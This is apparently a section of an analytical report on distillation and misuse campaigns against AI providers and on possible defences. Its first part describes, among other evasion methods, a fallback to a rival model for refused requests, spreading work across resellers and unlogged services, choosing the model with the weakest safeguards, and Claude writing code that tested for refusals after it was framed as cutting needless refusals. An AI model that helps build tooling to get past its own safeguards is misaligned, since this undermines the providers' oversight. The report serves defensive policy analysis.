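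## Requests spread over resellers, unlogged services and rival providers

Sometimes a provider can't link two accounts because another company holds the evidence that connects them. A reseller knows which client sent each request, a cloud company knows who paid for it, and a rival provider's model may have completed the rest of the task. If an operator spreads work across all of them, their combined records can contain the complete history, but no single company can see all of it.

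### A platform with a second model for refusals

In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to AI models. Many of the researchers had ties to civilian or military institutions in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through servers in the United States to get around the block. It reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic couldn't read the requests afterwards.

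The developers knew that refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. The fallback also removed one of Anthropic's best warning signs. Suppose a project needs 200 requests and Claude would refuse ten of them. Without the fallback, Anthropic would block 5% of the project's requests, a hundred times the rate it measured in ordinary traffic. With the fallback, Anthropic receives 190 requests and blocks none, while the competitor receives only the ten sensitive ones.

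Anthropic seems to have found the platform because its operators were careless. The developers did some of their own work through resellers and false accounts, outside the unlogged service. The investigation began when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. That request would normally have gone through the platform.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and told government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, and the researchers still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. The developers also added an automatic test, run before each new release, that sent system prompts Claude normally rejects and failed if any of them reached Claude.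 Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented it as a way to reduce needless refusals.

The classifier worked better than the ban because it blocked every exchange related to the original request. Anthropic does not name the country or the institutions and does not claim that the researchers meant harm, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the work was. The case is still good evidence that an operator with paying customers can recover quickly from a ban.

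### One account, a dozen customers

Another account in the same report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, though it looked like one busy user. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them finished a whole grant application in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it.

Any monitor that treats each account as one person is less reliable on a shared account. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts. If twelve people share an account, each gets two or three of those places on average, which may be too few for the monitor to recognise any one project. The monitor may also mistake harmless questions from different people for parts of a single project. Among twelve customers, there are 66 pairs whose requests could fit together by chance.

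Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. That evidence identified the reseller but not the customers, who could presumably buy access from someone else.

The app studio that used Claude to deceive lonely people also split its work among AI companies. Claude held the conversations, another developer's model screened photographs and suggested replies for paid staff, and an image model made the profile pictures. Anthropic says no single exchange with Claude revealed the deception, and the other companies probably saw even less of it.

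### The routes in the government's advisory

The most detailed official account of divided access is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They used several routes, each of which hides something different from the company that owns the model:

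| Route | Who deals with the customer | What the model's owner may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's API, through false accounts | The owner | The customer's real identity |
| A cloud company that also sells the model | The cloud company | Registration and payment details |
| An aggregator, which offers many companies' models through one connection | The aggregator | Identifying metadata, which some aggregators remove automatically |
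| A transfer station | The reseller | The client's identity and country |
| Premium subscriptions shared by a team | The team's employer | Which person sent each request |

Sharing subscriptions saves money as well as hiding individual users. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, while an API customer pays for every token. If a $200 subscription allows work that would cost $1,000 through the API, a team that uses it fully pays a fifth of the API price. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), StepFun spread its work evenly over a pool of employees' accounts.

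Central software chooses among the routes by price and remaining quota, and switches automatically when a provider blocks one. Blocking only some of the routes therefore does little to stop the operator, who needs just one open. If an operator has five routes and each is closed 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be open 41% of the time. With ten routes, the figure rises to 65%.

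Automatic switching leaves evidence, however. If a provider closes one route and similar requests appear on another a minute later, both sets of requests probably come from the same operator. A provider could close routes at chosen moments to see where the traffic goes. It would need the cloud company or aggregator to promptly report the requests it received, and if the requests moved to a rival's model, it would need the rival's help.

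### What the agencies recommend

The agencies list signs of distillation that a provider can look for without reading any content. According to Help Net Security, these include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Each has an innocent explanation. A company may run jobs overnight, and a developer who buys a subscription for a large project may use all of it in the first week. The signs are therefore more useful for deciding which accounts to examine than for deciding which to ban.

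The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects to the agencies' advice that providers secretly alter their answers to users they suspect of distillation but have proved nothing against. There is also a practical objection, since the advisory says distillers already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and the altered version gets 80%, their expected scores on 200 questions with known answers are 180 and 160, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance. Small changes of style are harder to detect, but probably do less to spoil the training data.

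Another suggestion is differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to outputs. Researchers developed it to hide whether any one person's record is in a dataset. A distiller wants to learn the model's general behaviour, and can average away much of the noise by collecting more answers. Averaging 100 independent noisy measurements reduces the error to a tenth of that of a single measurement, while an honest customer who asks once gets the full error.

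### How strong the government's evidence is

The advisory specifies which company used which model and for what purpose, but gives few details of how the agencies know. Some of its evidence is not independent, because Anthropic had already reported in February both the network of more than 20,000 accounts and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 is from September 2025, and the advisory says R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the period they give is wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could use without a false account because OpenAI released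 it for download.

The advisory also repeats the White House's disputed claim that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, without explaining how Moonshot could have done so in the short time available.

The agencies say China's government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they do not claim that it ordered them. SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

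Chinese documents better support part of the advisory. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents show distillation from American models moving from universities into ordinary industrial use, with official encouragement, software to automate it and specialists to prepare the data. This makes it more believable that large Chinese laboratories distil American models, but it doesn't prove that any particular company used stolen cards or false identities.

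### Buying the answers afterwards

Some resellers keep the exchanges that pass through their systems and sell them to AI developers, so a distiller can get a model's outputs without sending any requests. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on transcripts from people who had used Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, and that it bought these transcripts from data vendors. Users of proxy services often don't know that the operator saves their conversations.

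Almost none of the defences described so far would stop this trade. The requests come from ordinary people with ordinary purposes, so neither their content nor their timing is suspicious. Altering answers for suspected distillers fails because the buyer has no account with the provider, and altering them for everyone would give every customer worse answers. Hiding the model's reasoning helps more, since a reseller can sell only what it receives or can get the model to reveal.

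According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect training data. The evidence is circumstantial, and reselling popular models might be profitable by itself. But an AI company would normally want its own reseller to offer its own models, so the absence of MiniMax's models is hard to explain otherwise.

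American companies may be part of this market. A joint congressional report published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) includes a finding that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A provider can forbid companies that build on its model from selling transcripts, but it will rarely know when one does.

### Looking for the weakest safeguard

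Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu wanted training data on cyberattacks. Its researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into practice problems and first tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. They used the other company's model to solve the problems and Opus mainly to grade the solutions.

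If several models can do a job, an attacker needs to get past the safeguards of only one. The cost of the attack is therefore

$$\min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n),$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of getting the help from model $i$. Suppose the costs are 40 hours, ten hours and two hours. If the first company improves its safeguards until they take 400 hours to break, the attacker still needs only two. The improvement matters if the first model is much better at the task, because the attacker then has to settle for less.

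Anthropic reports a case where this seems to have happened. Its biology classifiers confined a researcher in an unsupported region to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models, and it estimates that they gave limited, mostly clerical help. Zhipu lost less by turning to its second choice, because it could still use another company's best model. Anthropic was also partly responsible for the gap, since Opus 4.6 is one of its models. If a company adds strong safeguards to a new model but leaves a capable older one less protected, attackers can use the older one instead.

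### Identity checks

Anthropic can ask the holder of a suspect account to prove who they are, for example when it sees signs of unauthorised resale. This would make new identities, like those the biology platform came back under, more expensive. It would do less to stop a reseller, because one person with a genuine passport can pass the check and then serve a dozen clients. A shell company can also produce genuine registration papers, so to find its owner, a provider would have to ask who controls the company and compare its traffic with its stated business.

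Identity checks also reduce privacy. Some honest people have no document that the provider accepts, and others, such as journalists writing about their own government, have good reasons not to give a foreign company their name. Stored passport scans are also a target for thieves. Checking only suspected accounts limits the harm. In the earlier example of a million accounts, about 1,000 honest customers would have to prove their identity, instead of all of them.

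Identity checks are more objectionable when the provider uses them to exclude whole countries. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its regional rule denies those scientists a useful tool because of where they work. It also pushes them to the resellers that distillers use, where their legitimate requests make the distillers' traffic harder to find.

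Anthropic answers that a scientist's good faith may not be enough. It cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic research or defensive work. This is a serious argument for examining institutions as well as people. But any government could mislead its scientists, so the example supports careful checks on sensitive work more strongly than it supports denying all services to everyone in a country.

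### Trusted access

In biology, the text of a request often isn't enough to decide whether to answer it, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may need the same information. Anthropic says that, by design, its classifiers largely did not impede two of the biology projects in its report, because they could have led to medicines as well as harmful products. It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for approved users, and says other companies have taken similar steps. OpenAI's Daybreak programme takes this approach for cybersecurity.

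Some evidence favours restricting access. Anthropic found attempts to distil its generally available models but none to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers. When a model has few customers, resellers have few accounts to buy or steal, and unfamiliar patterns of use are easier to notice. But finding no attempts is weaker evidence than seeing an attack fail, particularly as distillers could get much of what they wanted from Opus.

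Reviewers can also wrongly approve or refuse access. On the biology platform, a grant application described civilian researchers, although the work was to take place at a military institute. A reviewer who checked only the applicants' employers might have approved it. A capable scientist at a small college, between jobs or in a poor country may have no institution that the reviewer recognises. If access to the best models depends on reputation, established laboratories will benefit more. Letting other scientists appeal to someone outside the company would be a reasonable protection.

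### Keeping records, and passing them on

Anthropic also argues that safe access to sensitive biology requires retaining some data. Without that data, a provider that gets a tip from another company about a customer has no past requests to investigate. In the biology case, Anthropic had something to investigate only because the developers had also used accounts outside the unlogged service.

A minimum retention period would help only against attackers who work faster than the records expire. If an attacker sends one part of a task each week, a 30-day record never contains more than five parts. A year's record would contain most tasks in full, but would intrude far more on users' privacy. Hospitals, law firms and companies with trade secrets chose zero retention because they don't want a second copy of their documents to exist, and any store of conversations can leak. The resellers' trade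 in transcripts shows that such material has buyers.

A narrower retention rule would probably achieve most of the benefit. A provider could keep only the requests that a sensitive-topic classifier marks, and limit who may read them. This rule would miss a decomposition attack made entirely of ordinary-looking questions, but so would most monitors with a complete record. For advanced biology, a provider could let customers choose between this limited retention and a model without the sensitive capabilities.

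Cloud companies and aggregators would have to cooperate, because they often know the customer when the model's owner doesn't. Their contracts could require them to check customers' identities, pass on a scrambled identifier for each end user, and act quickly on reports of abuse. Such an identifier would have let Anthropic see that a dozen people were using one account, if the intermediary was honest. Lawful resellers would probably comply, but transfer stations would not, because they exist to evade such rules. The requirements would help mostly by leaving transfer stations with fewer places to get access to models.

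Aggregators can fairly object that some customers use them to hide their identity from model companies. If a customer had the same identifier at every provider, companies could combine the medical question they asked one provider with the legal question they asked another. Using a different identifier for each provider would avoid this, and the aggregator could still link a customer's identifiers when investigators had good evidence of abuse.

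### Sharing between rivals

Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun exchanging information about distillation attacks. OpenAI has also shared what it learned about attacks on hidden reasoning through the Frontier Model Forum. The government's advisory recommends exchanging internet addresses, domains, the names of third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns.

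The gain from sharing discoveries could be large because operators reuse their infrastructure. Suppose a campaign uses three providers, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing it within a week. The chance that at least one notices is 66%, so if they shared every discovery and could recognise the same operator, each provider's chance of learning about the campaign would more than double. In Zhipu's case, one company received the practice problems and Anthropic received many of the answers for grading. Together, the two companies could see the purpose of both the problems and the answers.

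Mistakes spread in the same way. If each of the three companies flags 0.1% of honest customers, and all three ban anyone flagged by any of them, an honest person who uses all three has a 0.3% chance of losing every account. If they ban only customers whom two companies have flagged independently, that chance falls to about three in a million, but they catch only 22% of campaigns. It therefore makes sense for the companies to share evidence rather than verdicts, so that each checks its own records for confirmation before it acts.

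Sharing even simple evidence has privacy risks. Companies may hash IP addresses before sharing them, but there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so anyone who receives the list can hash every possible address and find the matches. Some cryptographic methods reveal only the entries that two lists have in common, but they require more complicated systems.

Competition law is another obstacle. Each company is generally free to choose its customers, but an agreement among rivals to refuse someone can be an illegal boycott. The risk is especially clear here because the companies share information about people who train competing models. If the leading American developers jointly cut off a start-up for suspected distillation, they would remove a future competitor and leave the start-up with no comparable supplier. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants to raise awareness without discouraging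 legitimate use, including authorised distillation. That aim is sensible, but a wrongly accused company would also need to see the evidence and have someone other than its rivals decide the case.

Providers would address much of the legal concern if they shared only technical evidence, made their decisions separately and kept a record that regulators could inspect. SecureWorld points out that the September advisory did not specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

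### What Washington had done by December 2026

In an April memorandum, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, he planned to give American AI companies information about such attempts and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry China's laboratories, but Kratsios argued that better detection could undermine companies that depend on distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

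In July the Commerce Department raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions and add companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named organisations. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had added no company to the list for distillation.

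Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the government should penalise distillation, because technical defences make copying harder but leave the copier no worse off for having tried. It proposes starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning the resellers and individuals involved, and blocking the laboratories from dealing with Americans only if they continue. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July that technology could also solve the problem.

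Zhipu's history suggests that the Entity List alone is not enough to prevent distillation. The US government listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, and Anthropic still caught it distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company, but Zhipu used false accounts. Just Security acknowledges that listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Sanctions on resellers look more promising, because several laboratories can depend on the same one, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi apparently did. But new resellers can replace those that close.

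Criminal charges would also be difficult to bring, because distillation is not illegal in itself and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. Using false credentials might, however, break the law against unauthorised access to computers. American courts would struggle to reach defendants in China. China could retaliate against strong sanctions, and Just Security considers limits on its exports of critical minerals the most serious possibility.

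Congress had not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The joint House report of 20 November recommends sharing information about threats and imposing costs on illicit extraction. Most of the legislative effort that month concerned computer chips. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, members of both parties wanted the annual defence bill to restrict exports further. Tighter limits on chips may give Chinese laboratories even more reason to distil.

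Kasanmascheff also describes a revised draft of the FRONTIER Act, published on 19 November, which would set a federal minimum for the safeguards on powerful models. This could make it less useful to shop around among American companies, as Zhipu did, but it would not cover foreign models or those that people have already downloaded. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Any of these bills that the old Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.
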